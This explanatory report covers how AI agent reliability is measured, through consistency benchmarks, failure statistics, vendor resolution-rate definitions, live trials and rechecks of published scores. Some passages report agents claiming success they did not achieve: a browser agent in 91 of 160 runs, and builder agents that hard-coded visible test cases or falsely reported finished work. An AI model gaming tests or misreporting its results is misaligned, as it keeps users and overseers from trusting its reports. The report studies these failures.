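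Their results are limited because the researchers used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and the previous section showed how much a scaffold can change results. They also set the temperature to 0 where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. The erratic agent would average 0.49 over five runs, rather than 0.36, because five runs sometimes agree by luck.

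In late November 2026 the tracker still had no results for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Two newer tests cover agents doing everyday work. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a set of 100 tasks with short requests and realistic files such as emails, receipts and calendar exports. On average, agents using the leading models failed to fully complete four in ten of the tasks. This average doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time.

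Microsoft's ThinkingBox is closer to a test of reliability. According to *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026), it grades agents on the records they leave behind and then checks whether they can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every attempt would do so only 36% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would do so 82% of the time.

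### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind has measured consistency in newer models, though on single questions rather than agent tasks. It released Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026, with a short announcement, Kelly's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026). The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four similar ones. They are meant to be easy for people. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Models answer without tools, and an older Google model grades the answers.

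The main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four of four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
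| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the steady agent. Its score hardly changes whether a question counts as solved after one success in four runs or only after four, so most of the questions it gets wrong are ones it always gets wrong. GPT-6.2 Sol can solve slightly more questions, but less dependably. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the family score to questions that a model missed in all six runs, and the other half to questions that it sometimes got right.

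Requiring 16 correct answers also magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 points on the family score. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which the researchers count as failures. If they had counted refusals and answers cut off by the length limit as correct, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

Reliability also depends on a model's settings. When the researchers lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from its highest setting to low, its success on a single attempt fell by only 3 points, but its family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that reported only the average could switch to the cheaper setting, and its customers would see little change in the published figure.

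Google made this test and a rival's model came first, so the result doesn't promote Google's own models. The researchers included a question only if at least one model on a panel had failed it. By the end, the panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the questions may have captured more of the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. This concern is weaker because almost all the models in the main comparison came out after the questions were complete. The lead is also uncertain, since the margins of error for the top two models, about 4 and 5 points, overlap.

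Because of this selection, the scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary questions. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of a sample of the questions correctly, which is below the leading models' rate on a single attempt. No volunteer answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

### What 400 tasks can establish

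If an agent succeeds on 380 of 400 perfectly graded tasks, and those tasks are independent and typical of the work ahead, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate runs from about 92% to 97%. For a buyer with 10,000 tasks a month, that means between about 330 and 760 failures a month. The interval accounts only for chance, not for an easy selection of tasks, a lenient grader or failures left out of the count.

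Tasks from live customers are rarely independent. One customer may have a messy calendar or write vague requests, so several of its tasks fail together. Suppose the 400 tasks came from 20 customers with 20 tasks each, and the correlation between outcomes for the same customer is 0.2. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per customer and r is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 400 tasks carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. The interval widens to about 88% to 98%, or between 200 and 1,200 failures a month.

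The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In Humanity's First Exam, the correlation between similar questions in the same family ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. Customers' tasks could be more or less alike than these questions, and a company with the logs could calculate the correlation for them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list dependence between failures as one of the main difficulties in analysing records from real use.

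The same formula shows why repeated runs can't replace a wide range of tasks. Suppose a tester runs 80 tasks five times each. For the erratic agent, every run adds new information, so the test is as informative as 400 independent tasks. The steady agent gets the same result on all five runs of a task, so its test is only as informative as 80. A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between repeated runs, which measure how consistent an agent is, and new tasks, which measure how widely it succeeds.

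Dependence also weakens a common safeguard, using a second agent to check the first. If each agent misses 5% of cases and their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.2, both miss about 1.2% of cases, nearly five times as many. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model often failed together, and warn against simply multiplying their success rates.

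Demonstrating very high reliability takes many runs, even if none of them fail. An agent whose true success rate is 99% has a 5% chance of completing about 300 tasks without a failure (0.99^299 is just under 0.05). A tester who sees 300 successes in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%. A claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000 successes without a failure. As a rule of thumb, after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If one run fails, the 99% claim requires about 470 runs instead of 300.

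A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the leading models in Humanity's First Exam solved at least one question in each of the 136 families, but Kelly and colleagues still give an interval of 97.3% to 100% for that result.

These numbers also hold only if the agent stays the same throughout the test. Pan and colleagues argue that after any change to the model, prompt or tools, the company must retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. A company that updates its agent every month would need to complete 3,000 runs between updates to support a 99.9% claim for each version.

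## Live testing by the company that sells the agent

Few testers can afford 3,000 benchmark runs for every new version of an agent, but a busy customer-service operation handles that many requests in a few hours. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats from one month at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Live testing on that scale can reveal faults that occur once in several thousand tasks. Real customers also make requests that benchmark designers wouldn't think of, and they leave out details that a written test would supply.

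A company that tests its agent on live requests loses control over the test. Requests change from week to week, so a rising success rate may mean easier requests rather than a better agent. The right answer is also often unknown. Benchmark designers decide in advance what the shop's database should contain after a correct refund, but when a real customer says that a parcel never came, the agent may pay the refund without anyone learning whether the parcel arrived. As with any live task, nobody can repeat the attempt.

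A control group makes up for part of this loss. In the second half of August 2024, Alibaba gave an agent to 302 randomly chosen workers, who supervised it on standard requests, while another 345 workers handled every chat themselves. On these requests, the agent shortened chats by about a sixth and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same issue didn't clearly change in the main analysis, although an hour-by-hour version found an increase. Alibaba ran the experiment and one of the researchers works there, so the study is only partly independent. But random assignment makes it much easier to separate the agent's effect from a change in the customers.

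### Which users and tasks the company admits

Alibaba's software sent most incoming chats straight to people, and the agent could attempt only those about standard issues, which made up 5.8% of the total. The agent handled 11,069 of these chats under supervision and finished 35% of them without a person taking over. If those proportions held for the whole service, the agent would finish about 2% of all chats without a person taking over (0.058 × 0.35).

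An agent's success rate means little without the share of the work it attempted. Intercom, which sells customer-service software and an agent called Fin, gives both numbers for one client, Lightspeed, in its buyers' guide *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*. Fin takes part in 99% of Lightspeed's conversations and resolves 65% to 72%. An agent that took part in only half of the conversations and resolved 80% of those would have a higher success rate, but it would resolve only 40% of all conversations.

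If the seller of the office agent chose firms with tidy calendars and patient staff for its trial, other buyers should expect a lower rate. Intercom advises buyers to ask for results 30, 60 and 90 days after launch, because early rates on easy questions don't represent later performance on all of a company's requests.

### Whether a customer's silence counts as success

Most customers leave a chat without rating it. On Taobao, 17% of chats received a rating. A company that wants to report a success rate for all its chats has to decide what to assume about the unrated ones.

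Intercom can count a conversation with its AI agent, Fin, as resolved even if the customer never says the answer helped. Sher explains Intercom's billing rules in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. In a "confirmed resolution", the customer indicates that the answer helped. In an "assumed resolution", the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. If a frustrated customer simply leaves, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and charges its client $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the chat to a person.

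The rules exclude some doubtful cases. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, the chat doesn't count as resolved. Intercom also deducts a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. A customer who phones instead would not trigger that deduction, a gap that prompted a thread on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026).

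Other sellers define the same word differently. Salesforce describes how it measures the agent on its own help site, and Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* gives the rule for agents that clients build with its tools. Sierra agrees on criteria with each client, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes "verified" from "contained" resolutions.

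| Seller | What counts as a resolution | Can a silent customer count? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help | Yes |
| Salesforce, own help site | The chat ends without a handoff to a person | Yes |
| Microsoft | The customer answers "yes" to a closing survey or leaves without responding | Yes |
| Zendesk, contained | The agent handles a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up | Yes |
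| Zendesk, verified | Further signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome | Depends on the check |
| Sierra | The criteria in the client's agreement | Depends on the agreement |

Salesforce tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately, which would let a reader see how much of the total comes from customers who said nothing further. Its software for clients also reports a "success rate", which its *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores* defines as the share of interactions with action steps that finished without errors. An agent that refunded the wrong order without a technical fault would still count as successful. A separate measure, the task resolution rate, uses an automated detector to judge whether the agent fully resolved the request.

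In May 2026, Zendesk changed its formula for the automated resolution rate to count contained chats as well as verified ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 chats, 100 involved only small talk, the agent passed 300 to people, 200 were contained and 400 were verified. The rate would be 40% under the old formula and 60% under the new one, with no change in what the agent did. Zendesk warned clients that their rates might rise, and it still charges only for verified resolutions. It is also reclassifying up to two years of past chats under the new formula, so clients can compare months on the current dashboard, but screenshots taken before the change aren't comparable with new ones.

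#### Who grades the chats

For its verified resolutions, Zendesk has used a language model to read each conversation and decide whether the agent satisfied the request. Intercom also uses models to interpret customers' replies. In Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025), a small model recognised 91% of the replies that a larger model had labelled as negative feedback. It missed the other 9%, so even an explicit complaint can go uncounted. The 91% figure measures only agreement between the two models, and Intercom acknowledges that the larger one also makes mistakes.

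Intercom's guide for buyers warns of a conflict of interest when a seller's AI grades its own conversations, especially if the grades determine the bill. It recommends asking how many resolved conversations customers reopen within 24 hours. The guide reports an average resolution rate of 76% for Intercom's agent, Fin, across 12,000 clients, but gives no reopening rate and doesn't split the 76% into confirmed and assumed resolutions.

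Charging by result gives clients a reason to check the results. Sher explains how they can find and open each conversation Intercom billed them for. A client could read a random sample of the assumed resolutions and estimate how many were real, which outsiders who see only the 76% figure cannot do.

#### What other measurements show about silence

The Taobao data provide a baseline that the sellers' figures lack. People handled nearly all of the chats, and after 43% of all chats the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. So a closed chat is weak evidence of a solved problem, even when no AI agent is involved.

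Customers whose chats the agent finished alone returned about as often as customers in comparable chats with human workers, but they gave ratings 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's communication style rather than to unsolved problems. The gap may also come from an imperfect comparison. The researchers matched chats on features such as issue type and customer history, but they could not tell which of the human-handled chats the agent would also have finished without help.

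In a survey of 2,000 consumers for NewtonX's *Most AI customer service deployments have a resolution problem* (2026), 24% said that AI alone had fully resolved their issue in their most recent interaction, and 11% had given up without complaining or following up. A rule that treats silence as resolution would count some of that 11% as successes. NewtonX did the research with Ada, which sells customer-service agents and benefits if companies become dissatisfied with their current ones. The survey also doesn't test Fin's 76% figure, since the consumers were recalling whatever system they had last dealt with.

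The same problem could affect the office agent's 95% success rate. Suppose users confirmed 80 of the 380 counted successes and said nothing about the other 300. If users had given up or done the job themselves in a tenth of those 300 tasks, the agent succeeded at 350 of 400 tasks, or 87.5%.

### When a person steps in

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and it told investors that the "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that the rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version that ran on Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. One executive had objected internally that the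 company was not disclosing that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Human help is often disclosed more openly than this, but it can still make the agent's contribution hard to measure. In 65% of the chats that the Taobao agent handled under supervision, a person took over. Monitoring software had detected a request beyond the agent's abilities in 44% of chats and a frustrated or doubtful customer in another 9%. In another 12%, the supervisor stepped in unprompted.

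After the technical takeovers, customers' ratings and return visits were about the same as in comparable chats that people handled from the start, but these chats took roughly a fifth longer. After the takeovers for frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower and more customers came back. A success rate for all the supervised chats would therefore reflect the work of both agents and people, so a buyer who planned to use the agent without the supervisors couldn't expect the same results.

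Sellers also get confused about definitions of human involvement. At an event in May 2025, Intercom told clients that a chat would not count as a resolution if their staff replied after Fin. A client challenged this in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), and Intercom corrected itself, saying that the chat still counts if Fin has given an answer and the customer doesn't ask for further help. A conversation can therefore count as a resolution by Fin even when a person supplied the better answer.

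According to OpenAI's account of Ada's work with its models, Ada could easily achieve "containment" rates of 80% to 100%, meaning that few customers ever reached a person. Ada adopted resolution as its measure because many customers who never reached a person still had their problem.

### What the company leaves out of the denominator

Suppose customers gave the office agent 500 tasks, and its seller left out the 100 that users abandoned. If the agent failed at all 100, its success rate was 380 out of 500, or 76%. If it finished all 100 before the users left, the rate was 480 out of 500, or 96%. The announced 95% is therefore compatible with any rate from 76% to 96%, a far wider range than the confidence interval for 400 tasks. The lower part of the range seems more likely, since people often abandon a task because it is going badly.

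If staff had quietly completed 40 of the 380 successes, the agent's own success rate would fall further, to as low as 340 of 500, or 68%.

Excluding some sessions is fair. On its own help site, Salesforce uses "abandons" for customers who open a session but leave before asking a question, so the agent never had a task to fail at. Microsoft uses "abandoned" for sessions in which the user engaged but which the system could not classify as resolved or escalated after an hour of inactivity. Excluding these sessions could hide real failures. If a seller reported only "excluding abandoned sessions", readers would not know which kind it meant.

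Salesforce began to count separately the customers who immediately ask for a person, because their choice is weak evidence of whether the agent could have helped. A seller could reasonably exclude them when measuring the agent's ability, but a buyer deciding how many staff to keep would need to include them, because somebody still has to answer them.

### The agent's own report

The easiest way to grade a live task is to accept the agent's statement that it finished. In a 2026 experiment, a browser agent attempted four tasks on simple websites, each twenty times with Mistral Small and twenty times with gpt-oss-120b. After each of the 160 runs, a program checked the web page against a condition that the experimenter had set in advance and hidden from the agent.

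The agent completed the task in 64 runs. In 91 others it reported success without having done the job, and in the remaining 5 it reached the step limit without reporting a result. It never reported a failure. Its reports implied a success rate of 97%, but the true rate was 40%.

The frequency of false reports varied widely by task. Both models logged in to a website correctly every time, but on a task with controls that change as the user works, 39 of the 40 runs ended in a false claim of success. When the agent had to delete items until one was left, Mistral Small made a false claim in 12 of 20 runs and gpt-oss-120b in 2.

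Earlier runs with a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, show how such a mistake can happen. The agent logged in, correctly took the new "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked the link, which logged it out. It still reported that it had logged in. It failed this way in 34 of 89 runs.

The agent's reports were more accurate when something went visibly wrong. When the experimenter cut off the login session partway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. An agent's reports of failure may therefore be worth recording even if its reports of success are not.

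One person ran this experiment on a few simple tasks, using models much weaker than the current best, so the 40% figure can't be used to estimate how a commercial agent performs. The experiment does show that claimed and actual success can differ widely. The office agent's seller could check calendars, sent mail and saved files instead of relying on claims of success, as Microsoft's ThinkingBox checks the records that agents leave behind.

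### Users' impressions

Asking users how well an agent works is better than asking the agent, but users can also be wrong about their own results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards, as Willison recounts, they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

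That slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. The intervals around both estimates included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR believes that AI probably did speed up the work, and that the true gain could be much larger because programmers left out of the study the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

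An outside analysis of the same data supports part of this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so their predictions were somewhat informative about where AI would help. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that measurement has also become harder because many programmers now run several agents at once. The time spent on one task is then a poor measure of how much work gets done.

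Self-reported gains are much larger than any of these estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between impressions and measurements. The survey and the trials covered different people and different work, so the contrast doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong. Even so, a seller who quotes satisfied users has shown that they like the agent but hasn't shown how often it succeeds.

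### Driverless cars as a comparison

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, also measures how its own product performs with real users. Its published analyses show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

These results are also self-reported, but outsiders can check them much more thoroughly than a resolution rate. An injury crash is a clearer event than an unsolved customer problem, and the people hurt have reason to report it. Waymo's rate is based on distance driven, so it can't leave out trips that went badly without misreporting its mileage. The company publishes its crash and mileage data for researchers to download. No regulator collects reports of failed customer-service chats, but since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required operators of driverless cars to report crashes, which gives outsiders a second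 list to compare with Waymo's.

The comparison depends on the human baseline, which is also the main subject of dispute. Police records miss many minor injuries, so analysts have to estimate how many crashes human drivers really have. They also have to match the human data to the places where the cars drive. Critics argue that an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars is too easy to beat, and that a sober driver in a new car would be a better comparison. The right baseline depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether the taxis reduce injuries should compare them with the traffic they replace, while a careful driver deciding whether to take one should compare them with a sober driver in a new car.

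Deaths are too rare to measure with the same confidence. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company needs several hundred million driverless miles before anyone can conclude much from the number of deaths. Injury-crash figures also leave out other failures, such as a car that stops in the road and blocks traffic.

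## How self-reported scores compare with independent ones

Companies' published scores hold up well on a plain exam. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared each model's published score on GPQA Diamond, an exam of 198 science questions, with the result of its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
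|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error shows how far chance would typically move a score. None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

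The table's Mistral row doesn't show how Mistral reports its own results, because Mistral didn't publish a GPQA score and Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that companies published, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the test would flag a company's score only if it was overstated by roughly 4 to 6 points, so the table doesn't rule out smaller overstatements.

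Averaging the seven differences makes the comparison more sensitive. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of about 1 point, so the companies' scores could systematically run anywhere from slightly below Epoch AI's to about 3 points above. If each company were as likely to score below Epoch AI's figure as above it, there would be about a 6% chance of at least six of the seven scoring above. The table therefore rules out gross exaggeration by these companies on this exam, but it is as consistent with a systematic excess of a point or two as with none.

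Comparing the companies' answers with Epoch AI's question by question would be a more precise test. Both used the same 198 questions, so this would remove the chance involved in choosing them, which alone produces a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The companies would have to publish their answers to make this possible.

Self-reported scores can be slightly inflated without any dishonesty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines how the scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and comparison, vary with the wording of the instruction. Most models' published scores were higher than their median scores across plausible wordings. A developer who reports the score from the prompt that worked best during development would produce this pattern while following the benchmark's rules.

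Two outside testers can also disagree. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, describes reruns of three models on 14 public tests. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched the official records, and randomness in the models' answers could explain the rest. On another test, the rerun used different examples from the official run because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, which comparing the two percentages alone would not have shown.

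### Easier tasks and a lenient grader

By early 2025, OpenAI and the makers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on a new benchmark of 300 tasks across 136 popular websites. At least two people graded each attempt from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

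OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%. The other four agents, including Browser Use, completed between 28% and 31%. All six agents are long out of date, but the study is still useful because the causes of the gap are unusually easy to trace.

The main cause was that WebVoyager's tasks were easier. They covered only 15 websites, and a language model had generated many of the tasks. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that searched Google and opened a result to look for the answer, but did nothing else on the website. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark.

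Operator's own results also suggest that task difficulty helps explain the gap between the scores. On the new benchmark's easy tasks, which a person can finish in five steps or fewer, it succeeded 83% of the time, not far below the figure for WebVoyager. On the other 217 tasks, it succeeded about 53% of the time. Customers with short, simple errands and customers with long ones could therefore have reached opposite opinions of OpenAI's claim.

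The grader was a second cause, at least for Browser Use, whose makers had relied on WebVoyager's automatic grader. That grader uses the agent's closing message, which often described things that hadn't happened. It agreed with human graders on only 74% to 79% of attempts, depending on the model behind it. Xue and colleagues built a better automatic grader that doesn't use the closing message, but Operator's score still depended on the model used as the judge. It was 72% with one model and 58% with another.

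The independent test also put some agents at a disadvantage. To limit costs, the researchers stopped Browser Use and two other agents after 25 steps. They stopped Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50 steps and turned off its extended reasoning. They also told the agents not to use Google, to measure how well they navigated websites. Few customers would impose such limits, so some of the independent scores are probably too low. The step limits can't explain Operator's result, since Operator ran in OpenAI's own interface and often produced more than 100 screenshots per attempt.

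### Examples the builder has seen

Developers can also tune an agent to the tasks they measure it on. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured an extreme form of this in *AgentSWE* by having coding agents build other agents. In ten of the benchmark's tasks, the builder gets a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two example cases it can use for testing during development. The testers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six cases the builder has never seen.

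In 11 of the 50 builds, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples. On the unseen cases, those 11 agents averaged 9.9. One builder had written its two example cases directly into the code.

This drop has other causes besides tuning to the examples. The unseen cases are a harder test because they deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the two examples leave out. Many of the agents also barely worked. The researchers traced runs on unseen cases across all the builds, and 58% of those runs failed basic checks, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

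The comparison is cleaner in five other tasks, where the builder improves an existing agent for a public benchmark and the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. The selected versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Part of that difference arises because the testers kept whichever version had the highest visible score, and a version can come first partly by luck.

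Some of the gains on visible cases clearly came from tuning agents to those cases. On the PinchBench benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that matched keywords in each task to instructions written for the visible task types. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 points on the unseen ones.

Scores also varied when the same builder repeated the same job. GPT-5.6 Sol added a feature to a tutoring program three times, and the builds scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on unseen cases. If a company announced only the third build, the score would be real but far above the average of 52.

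The builders' written reports were more accurate than their visible scores. In 6 of 42 final reports on newly built agents, builders claimed work that their own records contradicted. As in the earlier experiment with a browser agent, all the false reports claimed success, and the admissions of partial failure were accurate.

These results don't show how much companies overstate their figures. A seller with engineers and thousands of test cases has far less room to overfit than a coding agent with two examples. The builders were also models older than the current best. The office agent could still be overfitted to a lesser degree if its engineers had tuned it to the trial customers.

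Scores for DeepSeek's V4 model fit this pattern. The company's published scores put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, ran its own tests, some of them not public, in five areas and placed V4 about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek could not have tuned its model to tests it had never seen, so tuning to the public ones might explain the six-month difference. CAISI may also have tested skills at which V4 is weaker. CAISI's findings deserve some of the same caution as DeepSeek's, since it belongs to a government that wants American models to stay ahead.

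### A version customers could not buy

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. When o3 came out in April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested it and found that it solved about 10% of the problems.

Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. The dispute was therefore largely about which of the two scores should have been the main one reported.

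Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power, or the choice of problems may have mattered, because OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch AI's 290 and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5% on the full set.

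The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said in a statement quoted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Both scores were probably accurate, but a customer who bought o3 in April could not expect the performance OpenAI had announced in December.

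Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and could see most of the solutions, so some readers might suspect that it had trained on the answers. A later result doesn't support that suspicion. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 especially hard problems that OpenAI had access to, and 10 of the 20 that it didn't. This doesn't settle the question for o3, which is a different model and was tested on different problems, and the second group may also have been easier.

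The scores are now out of date. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026.

### Errors by the independent tester

FrontierMath also shows how an outside tester can get a score wrong. Until November 2025, Epoch AI gave models a tenth of the current token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write while working on a problem. It raised the limit because models kept reaching it. Epoch AI tested o3 in April with the smaller budget, which may have widened the gap between its score and OpenAI's.

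Connection failures affected some scores more than others. When Epoch AI tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries, and it marked them all wrong. The model scored 10%, and leaving out the failed problems would have raised that only to about 11%. For Grok 4, errors affected 8 of the 48 hardest problems, and its 2% score on that set was a single correct answer, so its true ability on those problems was very uncertain.

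After repeated timeouts while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model scored 31%, above the previous record of 19%.

When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. OpenAI and Epoch AI both used faulty problems to test o3, so the faults don't explain why their results differed, but they do make both scores harder to interpret.

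### A claim that was only partly confirmed

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to discover vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and to develop exploits, which turn a known weakness into a working attack. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so most outsiders could not test it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and came to different conclusions about the two skills.

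The evidence on exploits supported Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

Some of that evidence came from Anthropic. One of the benchmarks that contributed most to the jump was the company's own test of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts, which counts a contract as exploited if any of eight attempts succeeds. But the UK's AI Security Institute had also tested the model, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

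Sceptics had pointed to benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to the version tested. Some results came from an early internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. The mismatch with o3 was the reverse, since the company's announcement had described a stronger model than customers got. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so any difference between them would have been hard to see.

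The evidence on discovering vulnerabilities was much harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and such a sharp rise in spending on the search could have turned up many of the same flaws with an older model. The increases therefore support Anthropic less strongly than they appear to.

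Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding software vulnerabilities. AISLE, a start-up, said even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Glasswing. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But curl is an unusually hard test, and a model that finds little there could still find a great deal in ordinary software.

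Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities but that the size of the improvement was unclear. Measuring it would require giving the old and new models the same code and budget, then counting the confirmed vulnerabilities each found. Glasswing had no such control group, so even accurate reports from its members could not show whether they found more vulnerabilities because the model was better or because the search was bigger.

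### When gaps are small and when they are large

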